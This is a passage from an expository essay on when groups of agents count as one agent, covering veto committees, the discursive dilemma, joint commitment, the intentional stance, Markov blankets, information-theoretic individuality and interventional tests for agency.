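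If Alice wins the toss, the pair face a certain score of 0, whereas a second toss would again score ¼. They would keep tossing for ever unless they could commit to the first result. Garrabrant argues that rational agents should be able to do this, and to hold to a value such as fairness because they agreed on it earlier, or would have agreed. His case therefore depends on the agents' ability to keep commitments.

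Defenders of the axiom say that the pair care about how they reach an outcome as well as who gets the cake. If "Alice gets it after a fair toss" and "Alice gets it through favouritism" count as different outcomes, nothing violates independence. But a theory that lets people redefine outcomes after any awkward choice no longer predicts much.

### Committees with vetoes

A group can also fail to be an expected utility maximiser by violating completeness. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it won't swap one topping for the other. It has no preference between the two, but it isn't indifferent either, because an indifferent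 agent would swap if offered a penny to do so.

Nobody can exploit such a committee by leading it round in circles, since every change it accepts leaves all its members at least as well off. Wentworth also shows that if preferences over a finite set of options don't go in circles, they match those of some committee with vetoes, even if they have gaps. He suggests that markets work like this. Traders accept deals that suit them but never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution of wealth and another, and what it does next depends on its history.

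Wentworth thinks people may be committees too, and would bet that a complete brain scan would reveal several negotiating optimisers rather than one. His theorem gives this little support, because it shows only that behaviour with gaps looks like a committee's, which would be true whether or not the brain contained anything like committee members.

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about whether the gaps would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

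| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto an offer. John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So they sign a contract in advance in which each gives up his veto.

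If one of these changes comes up more often than the other, the contract could leave one of the men worse off. To prevent this, they let chance decide whether each man's promise takes effect, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Say that over a hundred evenings, ten that would have ended with mushroom now end with anchovy, and ten that would have ended with anchovy now end with pepperoni. They get ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni ones, so each man gains 10 points.

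Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same kind of contract works whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Members will keep signing these contracts until no such gaps remain, and the group's preferences then fit a utility function. They present this as a sketch rather than a full proof. It assumes that members agree on which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade. It also requires members who stand to gain from filling the gaps. A single agent with the same gaps has no such members, and critics doubt that it would have any reason to fill them.

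The argument predicts that a market should eventually act like a single maximiser, because if contracts between traders benefit everyone, somebody should be able to make money by arranging them. Wentworth and Lorell report that most economists think real markets don't act this way, and they ask why nobody has collected the profit. A likely answer is that the contracts are expensive to write and tempting to break. When his promise comes due, John has to eat anchovies and would rather not. Ngo makes the same point with Bob and the lost coin toss. Contracts push a group towards becoming one maximiser to the extent that its members can enforce them.

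### Is the whole the same kind of thing as its parts?

Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object, so that a whole can be part of something larger. Harsanyi's theorem easily meets this requirement, because it combines expected utility maximisers into another expected utility maximiser. But the new agent needs only the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, and nothing in that sum records that they were ever separate.

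A committee with vetoes fails if its members must have complete preferences, because the committee's preferences have gaps. It passes if the members' preferences may have gaps too, because a committee of such committees is also a committee with vetoes. Cutting and choosing fails because a rule for dividing cake can't have preferences about cake. Ngo's fuller design passes only if his conjecture is right and prices and votes work as beliefs and goals. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) meets the requirement for beliefs by multiplying the members' probability distributions, each raised to a weight, and rescaling the result into a single distribution.

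But Kulveit asks for more than a matching type. He wants the levels to be able to disagree, as when a company has a different picture of the world from its employees, and to have goals about each other, as when a company tries to make its staff more loyal. He says some people run their minds like a dictatorship, suppressing unwanted motives, while others look for arrangements that all their motives can trust. He hopes for mathematics that could define what it means for a larger agent to be kind to its parts. Harsanyi's sum can't express that, because it relates the whole to its members only through their weights. Ngo's coalition comes closer, since its members keep some power of their own, but it protects them through rules rather than through anything the whole wants for them.

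Some critics doubt that one theory can fit every level, because an animal's organs live or die together and the members of a human community mostly don't. Small communities where everyone knows everyone else can also manage without the bureaucracy that large ones need. A theory could still use the same mathematics at every level, but it would have to include how closely the parts' survival is linked and how well they can check on one another, which Harsanyi's formula leaves out.

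## When does a group of people count as one agent?

Harsanyi and Ngo both ask how agents could combine into a larger one, but neither gives a test for whether an existing group, such as a court or the bread company, is a single agent. Philosophers have proposed several tests. Some are about what the group does as a whole and others about how its members relate to one another, so a group can pass one test and fail another.

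The best-known test, from List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*, is whether the group has beliefs, desires or preferences, and the capacity to act on both. List uses the same conditions to argue for treating companies as agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that each condition is necessary and that together they are sufficient. None of the conditions requires a brain, so an organisation can meet them if its parts together perform the necessary functions.

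The group must also be consistent enough for its behaviour to make sense. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen lists three standards of rationality that List and Pettit set. First, a group's actions should fit its beliefs and desires. The bread company falls short of this if it expects flour prices to rise, wants to save money and has room to store flour, but doesn't buy early. Second, its beliefs and desires should fit one another, which they don't if it plans both to close and to expand its only shop. Third, its beliefs should be true as far as possible, and it falls short of this if its accounts still include flour that it used last month.

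A company, like a person, can make any of these mistakes and still be an agent. But the second standard is a special problem for groups, because a group can contradict itself even if none of its members does.

### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate the problem with a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. The judges think as follows:

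| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority's answer to every question, it will hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. This is the *discursive dilemma*. It arises because one pair of judges finds a valid contract, a different pair finds a breach, and only Judge 3 belongs to both pairs.

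The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on the first two questions and deriving the third, and then the defendant loses. It can also vote on liability alone, and then he wins. The outcome depends on the procedure, even though the judges hold the same opinions under both.

List and Pettit also describe an employee-owned company where three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. They think they should if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the guard, and the third can't bear the loss, so all three oppose giving up the rise. Yet each condition wins by two votes to one. If the company votes on the conditions and follows the result, it will do something that all three oppose.

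The questions may come up at different meetings. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A group that follows the majority each time may contradict its earlier votes.

### What the impossibility result rules out

A cleverer voting rule can't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved this for rules that meet three conditions:

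- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

According to their theorem, no such rule can always produce collective judgments that are complete (they settle every question), consistent, and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them).

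Two of the three judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "he broke it" and two accept "he isn't liable". Anonymity means that only the number of judges who accept a statement matters, and systematicity means that statements with equal numbers must be treated alike. So the court has to accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it finds a broken contract without liability, and if it rejects them, it finds liability without a contract or a breach. With an even number of judges, "liable" and "not liable" can each get half the votes, and the rule must then accept both or neither.

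A group can avoid this problem only by giving up one of the conditions. It can let a director settle everything, which violates anonymity, or it can treat some questions as premises and derive the rest from them, which violates systematicity. But people may disagree about which questions are the premises. For example, someone who is sure that the defendant isn't liable could reason backwards and conclude that either the contract or the breach is doubtful.

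A group can also leave some questions open. With three questions, it will never contradict itself if it accepts only statements that more than two thirds of its members accept. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts them all, and her views are consistent. In a court of three, however, "more than two thirds" means everyone, and these judges would decide nothing.

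Sometimes the members' opinions happen to fit a pattern that gives the group consistent views by majority vote. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all to one side of those who answer no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, and since that person's views are consistent, the majority's are too. Discussion may help to produce this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

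In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit argue from this that a rational group's view on a question generally can't be a function of its members' views on that question alone. It has to depend on their views across many questions. A second court might have one judge who answers yes to all three questions and two who answer no to all three. In both courts, two of the three judges think the defendant isn't liable. But if both courts vote on the contract and the breach and derive the answer on liability from those votes, the first finds him liable and the second doesn't. The judges' views on liability alone therefore don't determine the ruling.

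This gives a group views of its own in a modest sense. List and Pettit don't believe in a group mind that exists independently of its members, since the ruling depends entirely on what the judges think and how the court combines their votes. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that their main argument is still invalid, because it doesn't follow that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about individuals. The two courts make this objection look strong, since anyone who knows all nine answers and the procedure can work out each ruling in a few seconds. The theorem rules out one simple way of deriving the group's views from the members' views, but leaves more complicated ways open.

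In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) dispute the theorem's conditions, which they think can't naturally be read as a description of groups. If they are right, the theorem can't show how often real groups have views that differ from their members', and someone would have to study actual boards and committees to find out.

The pay rise case also shows that a group agent might need its members to agree on the procedure for making decisions, rather than on each decision. The employees don't agree with the decision, but each may still do better in a company that decides consistently than by leaving or working in one that doesn't. Ngo's subagents reach a similar agreement before they make any decisions.

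### Two people out for a walk

Other philosophers begin with the members and ask what makes them a group. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines Sue walking along a road when Jack begins to walk beside her. Gilbert argues that they aren't walking together, even if both hope to go on side by side and each knows that the other hopes so.

Her evidence is that if Jack gets ahead while the two are out on a walk together, Sue can tell him with some impatience to slow down, and both will understand that she has a right to. If each merely has the private goal of staying near the other, Jack is acting against his own interests by getting ahead, but Sue has no standing to complain. Announcing their goals would let Jack predict that Sue will try to keep up, but it wouldn't put either of them under an obligation.

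Gilbert thinks the missing element is a *joint commitment*. In her example, Jack asks whether he may join Sue, and she says she would like some company. Each has offered to be bound if the other is too, so the commitment binds both at the same moment. An exchange of promises is different because each person makes a separate commitment, and the other can release them from it. Gilbert (2022) adds in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that anyone who wants to leave early needs the others to agree. She calls people who are jointly committed a *plural subject*.

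A plural subject can have a belief or a rule instead of a goal. Suppose Jack and Sue have told each other that the weather is lovely. If they meet a friend who complains of the heat, Sue can answer that "we" think it's great. If Jack keeps letting Sue decide where they turn, it can become their rule that she decides, and she can object when he takes over. Gilbert believes that social groups in general are plural subjects, from couples on a walk to families and guilds.

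A joint commitment is stricter than an agreement as defined earlier, which lasts only while each part does at least as well by staying. If Jack gets a blister and would be better off at home, the agreement ends, but the commitment holds until Sue lets him go.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, a central question in this field is whether ideas about individual agency are enough to explain acting together. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that they nearly are. He thinks people's ability to form plans and stick to them over time, with a few additions, explains small-scale joint action.

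On his account, Jack and Sue share an intention when their individual intentions interlock. Each intends that they walk together, partly because of the other's intention to do so. If Jack planned to steer Sue by the elbow whatever she wanted, his intention wouldn't interlock with hers. Their detailed plans also have to mesh, so they can't each insist on a different route. Each responds to what the other does along the way, and each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is common knowledge between them.

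Nothing in that list is an obligation. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually owe each other something, because they have encouraged each other's reliance, but he treats this as ordinary morality rather than part of what it is to share an intention. One test of the disagreement is a case where Jack and Sue say at the start that either may wander off without a word. If they can still walk together on those terms, the obligation isn't essential.

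In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert argues against Bratman's view that shared intentions are made up of personal ones. Suppose Jack and Sue set out for the top of a hill, and halfway up each decides not to go on but doesn't tell the other. Gilbert holds that they still share the intention to reach the top, and that either could complain if the other turned back. On Bratman's account, they no longer share it. If Gilbert is right, two people can jointly intend something that neither of them intends, much as the employees' company can choose a sacrifice that none of them wants. But Bratman can reply that Jack and Sue are left with only an obligation to consult each other before turning back.

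A crowd leaving a stadium fails both tests. Everyone wants to get out and knows that the others do too, and people adjust their pace to those around them. But if a man turns back for his scarf, nobody can accuse him of letting the crowd down. He would also have gone home even if the others hadn't, so his intention doesn't depend on theirs.

The bread company is harder to classify. Its founders may well have made a joint commitment. A van driver who joined years later has contractual obligations, but he may never have expressed readiness to be bound together with the rest of the staff, and may not care whether the company sells bread as long as it pays him. Gilbert considers a similar question about the United States and answers that a nation may not be a clear example of a social group. She could say the same of a large company.

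In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers two people singing a duet, but it wouldn't cover an orchestra with a conductor or a company with managers.

List and Pettit's conditions give nearly the opposite results. The company is a standard case for them. Pettit asks only that members go along with what the group does, as the van driver does every morning. The crowd doesn't meet the conditions because it has no way of forming a view or settling on a goal. Jack and Sue meet them only in a thin sense, since for an hour they have a joint aim and can act on it, but they need hardly any views as a pair. A group can therefore have either strong commitments among its members or an organised group mind without the other.

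### Prediction as the test

Dennett's test is looser. On his view, a system is an agent if we can predict it well by treating it as one. We assume it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to do what serves those wants. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*.

Dennett distinguishes the intentional stance from two other ways of predicting things. From the *design stance*, we expect a computer to show an L when we press the L key, because someone designed it to. From the *physical stance*, we might predict that the key won't work because spilled water has ruined it. A person playing chess against a computer does best with the intentional stance. She assumes that the program wants to win and asks what a good player would do next, since working out its move from the circuits would take far too long.

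Many things pass this test. Dennett applies it to most mammals, and to plants that "want" to blossom in spring. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that thermostats pass too easily, and proposes that we should explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only when this unites behaviour that physical explanations leave unconnected. A thermostat turns the heating on and off by one simple mechanism, so saying that it wants the room warm adds nothing. A hungry dog may dig, whine at a door or carry its bowl to its owner, and wanting food explains all these different movements.

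The crowd shows why some such limit matters. When stewards close a gate, the crowd moves to another, as a single creature that wanted to leave would. But we could predict the same thing by assuming that each person wants to go home, and we could then also predict that parents will wait for their children. Moen reads Dennett as requiring that the intentional stance give predictive power that no other strategy can. By that standard, the crowd isn't an agent. Jack and Sue probably aren't one either, since we can predict their walk well enough from their separate wishes. The bread company has a better claim to being an agent, because a rival that learns of a bad harvest can predict that the company will raise its prices, without knowing who works there.

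List and Pettit apply Dennett's method to groups. They say that predicting what a company will do by looking at its staff is like taking the physical stance towards a computer, while predicting it from the company's own aims and beliefs is like taking the intentional stance.

Moen objects that members often have reasons to vote dishonestly. Suppose the three judges vote only on whether there was a valid contract and whether it was breached. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but no breach, and she can see that the defendant is about to lose. If she also votes that there was no contract, the court rules that way by two votes to one and the defendant wins, as she thinks he should. The court has then officially found that there was no valid contract, although two of its three judges privately believe there was. If they are right, the court has a false belief, which we could have predicted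 from what Judge 1 wanted but not by treating the court as a rational agent that seeks the truth. Moen concludes that the intentional stance towards groups is reliable only in ideal circumstances. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) examines whether group agency is merely a fiction.

The example shows that a group's internal politics can make it a poor judge of facts. It is less clear that this stops the group from being an agent, since we still treat people as agents when they hold convenient false beliefs. Moen answers that a person, unlike a group, doesn't consist of several agents. He concedes that if this is wrong, and it is still reasonable to treat persons as agents, it may be reasonable to treat groups as agents too. Levin and Ngo both think that a person does consist of several agents. Ngo describes subagents that exaggerate to get their way, so on his view we should expect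 something like strategic voting even inside a person. The objection should therefore carry little weight with anyone who already believes that a human mind is made of smaller agents.

### Can we restate group action as individual action?

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends a more thorough individualism. He argues that sentences about what groups do can be true without there being any agents except people. Take "Jack and Sue moved the bench". It has two readings:

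- For each of them, there was an event of moving the bench that he or she brought about.
- There was one event of moving the bench that each of them helped to bring about.

A sentence saying that two people moved something can be read in two ways. On the first reading, for each person there was an act of moving it, possibly on different days. On the second, there was one act of moving it that each person took part in, so they moved it together. The readings differ in the order of "each" and "there was", and neither includes a third agent called "the pair". Ludwig treats institutions similarly. When a spokeswoman announces that the bread company will raise its prices, she is still the one making the announcement, but her words count as the company's because people have accepted that someone in her role speaks for it.

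Bratman's account suits an individualist well. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* explains that he aims to find a structure of individual intentions that functions as a shared intention, though he may sound as if he wants a group to be the subject of that intention.

List and Pettit can accept that a group contains nothing except its organised members, but they would deny that this restatement lets us explain what happens without group agents. The company's view about prices may depend on what dozens of people think about many other questions, and a different set of opinions might have led to the same view. A supplier who tried to predict an order from the members alone would have to gather all those opinions and learn how the company combines them. It is far easier to ask what the company is trying to do and what it believes about flour.

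That is a good reply to someone who thinks that talk of group agents is useless, but Ludwig can accept that it is useful and still deny that it is literally true, just as it is useful to say that the sun rises. To show that groups really are agents, List and Pettit also need Dennett's claim that being an agent consists in being predictable as one. Someone who accepts this claim can answer Ludwig much as McMillen and Levin answered the objection about chemistry, since a person's actions can also be restated in terms of the person's parts. Without Dennett's claim, one can accept everything List and Pettit say about courts and still hold that only the individual judges are agents.

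### Four groups compared

An ant colony and a market are worth adding as cases because both can produce good results that no member planned. Prices may work as a market's beliefs, as Ngo proposed, but they don't give it a goal. Wentworth's market doesn't even prefer one distribution of wealth to another. The verdicts below are reasonable applications of each test, though some could be disputed.

| Criterion | Crowd leaving a stadium | Market | Ant colony | Company |
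|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit: beliefs, goals and consistent action | No | No, for lack of a goal | Possibly, when it chooses a nest | Yes, if its procedures keep its views consistent |
| Gilbert: joint commitment | No | No, beyond particular deals | No | Perhaps, if the staff have committed themselves jointly |
| Bratman: interlocking intentions | No | No | No | Only in small teams without a boss |
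| Dennett: we predict it best as one agent | No, because individual aims predict as much | Doubtful, because prices resemble beliefs but nothing resembles a goal | Yes, for nest choice | Yes, for much of what it does |

The verdicts differ because Gilbert and Bratman require members who can make commitments or plans with one another, which ants can't do, while Dennett, List and Pettit look at how the group as a whole behaves, whatever its members intend.

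## Can an agent's boundary be found by measurement?

The philosophers' tests start with a group that somebody has already chosen, such as three judges or two people on a walk. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors to another planet who don't know what life there looks like and can only take measurements. The visitors would need a method for finding individuals that doesn't rely on recognising a skin or a cell wall. Researchers have tried to define such a method using the mathematics of probability, information and causation.

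### What screens the inside from the outside

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once we know them, make a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. In symbols, with | meaning "given":

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Suppose the water around a bacterium is equally likely to be rich or poor in sugar. A receptor on the cell's surface reads the water correctly 90% of the time, and the chemistry inside the cell matches the receptor 90% of the time. The inside then matches the water 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so we can learn something about one by measuring the other. But if we already know that the receptor reads "rich", the inside has a 90% chance of being in its "rich" state, whatever the water is like. This makes the receptor the Markov blanket in this example, though a real cell's blanket also includes the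 parts that act on its surroundings, such as the tails it swims with.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a theory of life, the *free energy principle*, on this idea. In *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013), he argues that if things affect one another only at short range, distant things must be independent once we know the state of whatever lies between them. Blankets would then form without a designer. He also argues that the states inside a blanket will appear to model the world outside and to act on it in ways that keep the system intact.

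For example, a human body is nearly always close to 37°C, so a temperature of 32°C is improbable, or "surprising" in the technical sense. Shivering moves the body back towards its probable states, so we can describe the body as reducing surprise, or as acting on a prediction that it will be at 37°C. Active inference, the theory Ngo borrows for his coalitions, turns predictions into goals by treating the predicted state as a setpoint.

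### One blanket around many cells

In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. When three cells stick together in a drop of water, part of each cell's membrane faces the water and part faces a neighbour. The water can affect the cells only through the parts that face it, so those parts together form the blanket of the whole clump. The membranes between neighbours still separate one cell from the next, but they are now inside the larger system.

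The engineer Bert de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives three conditions under which a group of such agents can count as one agent:

- The agents influence one another only through their blankets, with no direct link from one inside to another.
- Each agent's own processing runs faster than the influence of the agents on one another.
- The group as a whole keeps to a stable range of states while using energy, as a living body does.

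De Vries's example is a team of three football robots. When the first robot intends to pass, it signals the second, which gets ready. The team's senses are everything the robots observe of the ball, the pitch and their opponents, and its actions are everything the robots do to these. The signals between players are part of the team's inner workings. De Vries presents this as a sketch and doesn't prove that a real team would meet the conditions. Football might make the second condition hard to meet, because a player has only a few hundred milliseconds to choose between passing and shooting, and may have to react to a teammate just as quickly.

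Levin's tissues might not fully meet the first condition. Gap junctions connect the insides of cells directly, so cells that share voltage this way are less well screened from one another. A modeller can get around this by counting the current through the junction as part of both cells' blankets. But the more freely the cells share their contents, the less reason there is to treat them as separate agents, and at the extreme there would be one agent with no subagents.

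Companies raise a different problem. A football robot only plays football, but the woman at the bread company also has a life at home. If the company's blanket includes all her dealings with the outside world, her phone calls to her mother are among the company's actions. We want to include only what she does for the company, but de Vries's conditions give no way to identify that. They also don't require any part to gain by belonging, so a team of conscripts could meet them as easily as a team of volunteers.

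### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Three ponds sit on a hillside, each overflowing into the one below. Once we know how much water has left the middle pond, we can learn nothing more about the bottom pond by measuring the top one. The flow from the middle pond is therefore a Markov blanket between the other two, but nobody would call the bottom pond an agent.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that writers on the free energy principle use "Markov blanket" for two different things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for a feature of a statistical model that shows which variables a modeller can ignore. Friston and others also use it for a real boundary that an organism maintains. Finding a blanket in a model doesn't establish that a real boundary exists.

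Whether the data show a blanket can depend on how often a laboratory measures the bacterium. At one measurement a second, the receptor may screen the inside from the water almost perfectly. At one an hour, the receptor will have changed many times between measurements, so its last reading will no longer screen off the water, even though the bacterium works the same way.

Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied that the principle is a way of modelling systems that look as if they model their surroundings, so using it doesn't confuse a model with the world. Other defenders accept that blankets are everywhere. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* applies the principle to any physical thing that we can distinguish from its environment. This answers the objection about ponds, but if everything has a blanket, finding one doesn't show that we have found an agent.

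De Vries also helps the critics by conceding that the equations describe how the inner states move, and that reading those states as beliefs about the outside is an extra step that doesn't follow from the equations. So a blanket is best treated as evidence that a system is partly separate from its surroundings, but it doesn't settle whether the system has goals.

### Information that lasts

Krakauer and his colleagues look for persistence instead of separation. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. Their simplest measure is

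*A*\* = *H*(next state) − *H*(next state | present state)

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit before anyone tosses it. Take a system with two equally common states that stays as it is 88% of the time. If we know its present state, our uncertainty about its next one falls from 1 bit to about 0.53, so *A*\* is 0.47. If the system stays as it is 98% of the time, *A*\* rises to 0.86.

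A system can be predictable because of its surroundings, so they add two more measures. *A*, without the star, is how much the system's present state helps predict its next state when the environment's state is already known. They call *A*\* "organismal" individuality. They call *A* "colonial" individuality because they think it suits organisms such as microbes, which depend on constant interaction with their surroundings. *nC* is how much the environment's state helps predict the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. It measures how far the environment determines what happens, as when temperature differences produce a whirl in a fluid.

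They illustrate the measures with a system and an environment that can each be in one of two states, +1 or −1. Simple versions of this model give the following values, in bits:

| What the system does next | Environment | *A*\* | *A* | *nC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present state | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the environment | Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the environment | Stays the same 98% of the time | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
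| Goes to +1 if system and environment match, otherwise to −1 | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row describes a weathervane in a place where the wind rarely changes. Its direction today predicts its direction tomorrow very well, so *A*\* is high. But all of that persistence comes from the wind, so *A* is zero. Krakauer and his colleagues would say that the system has taken in information about its environment, as a well-adapted organism does, but that comparison seems to overstate what a weathervane does.

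In the fourth row, neither the system nor the environment predicts anything alone, but together they predict the next state perfectly. This is *synergy*, information that several parts carry jointly and that no part carries alone. (Riedl has used a test for synergy on groups of language models.)

We can look for a boundary by trying different ways of dividing the measured variables into system and environment. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that *n* variables can be divided in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. That is 1,022 for ten variables and about 10¹⁵ for fifty, so nobody can check them all in a large system. An earlier version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), suggests adding variables to the system step by step until prediction stops improving. We predict an animal's movements better if we include its metabolism as well as its muscles, but adding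 the limbs of a second animal probably won't help.

However, the 2020 paper acknowledges that *A*\* and *A* never fall as the system grows. If two coins on different tables each keep the same face up from one day to the next, each coin has an *A*\* of 1 bit and the pair has an *A*\* of 2 bits, even though the coins are unrelated. By this measure alone, the best individual is the whole system we measured. Krakauer and his colleagues say that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size, but they leave the choice of penalty open.

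Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, dealt with this by dividing each group's score by the number of its members, so that counting unrelated coins together no longer raises the score. They applied the measure to a simulated ecosystem in which each species' success depends on how many members the other species have, and a mutation turns an offspring into a member of another species. For each mutation rate, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations and compared groups of different sizes.

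At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species had the highest average scores per species. At 0.04 groups of three scored highest, and at 0.042 and 0.045 single species did. Above about 0.05 no stable populations formed, and the scores fell to zero. The simulation had no built-in group-level rules, so the groups arose from species reproducing, mutating and affecting one another's chances.

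This is a good example of measurement finding a unit that nobody would have guessed, and of the best unit changing with conditions. But it is evidence of persistence, and a system can persist without pursuing anything. A stone slab with one of a thousand possible inscriptions carries about 10 bits from one year to the next, yet nothing restores the slab if someone chips it. Krakauer and his colleagues recognize this problem and say that a full account would need some mechanism that corrects errors, such as the ones that hold a body near its normal state, to separate living individuals from other lasting things.

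### Changing what actions do

Watching a system may not be enough to find its boundaries. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that exact copies of an object contain the same information, so no measure of that information can tell them apart. It also uses interventions, which means changing something and observing what else changes.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to test for agency itself. It proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to price.

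Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. Choosing left now usually takes it to the right, and the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the new ice will choose left. The experimenters have to give it the chance to learn, for example through repeated trials, because a mouse that doesn't know about the change can't respond to it.

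Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. Experimenters change how one part of the system works, record which other parts change how they work in response, and repeat this for each part. An algorithm then uses the results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under certain assumptions.

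A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't respond to a change in what its own action does. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most AI systems trained by reward, because the way such a system responds is usually fixed once training ends.

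Suppose de Vries's robots usually attack down the left wing, but heavy rain floods that side of the pitch and stops the ball from rolling. If the robots learn to attack down the right, the team passes the test. If their programs stopped learning before the match and don't account for puddles, the team fails, though the team and its engineers together might still pass. A team with fixed programs could still meet de Vries's three conditions, so the two tests can give different results for the same robots.

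Passing doesn't show that the team is one agent rather than several. The stadium crowd moves to another gate when stewards close one. It looks like an agent if our model includes only which gate the crowd uses and how many people leave. If the model also includes each person's path, we find thousands of agents who each want to go home.

The bread company raises the same question, because the agent that adapts might be the manager who sets the price. One way to find out would be to replace employees one at a time and repeat the test. If the price still responded to customers after the company had replaced every employee, the adaptation would belong to the company's organisation at least as much as to any one person. This wouldn't work for the crowd, because it has no organisation that a newcomer could join.

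### Is agency relative to a point of view?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their test depend on which variables the modeller includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They count something as an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that we can't establish whether a system has any of these properties without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together these choices form a *reference frame*.

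In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, someone feels her way across a dark room with a stick. It makes sense to count the stick as part of her, because she meets the world at its tip. If she is looking at the stick in her hand, it makes more sense to count it as an object outside her. We need a causal model to decide whether a system is the source of its own actions, and so we have to choose variables.

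Goals are even harder to identify by measurement. A broken thermostat whose output is always 20°C behaves as if it had the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. Any behaviour is also consistent with valuing every outcome equally, since a system with no preferences has no reason to act one way rather than another. To rule out such explanations, we need some further principle, such as preferring simple explanations or, as in Dennett's intentional stance, useful ones. Whether a system adapts also depends on whether we choose to describe its actions or the rule behind them. If a man takes an umbrella whenever it rains, and only then, his actions change from day to day while his rule stays the same.

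The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say they have yet to define a frame precisely or give a formal proof. Their examples make a strong case that some choice is always necessary, but a weaker one that these choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it isn't arbitrary. A passenger walking down a train moves at one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and a simple rule converts one into the other. There is no such rule yet for agency, so if a company is an agent in one model and not in another, there is no formula for reconciling the two findings.

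### One correct unit or several?

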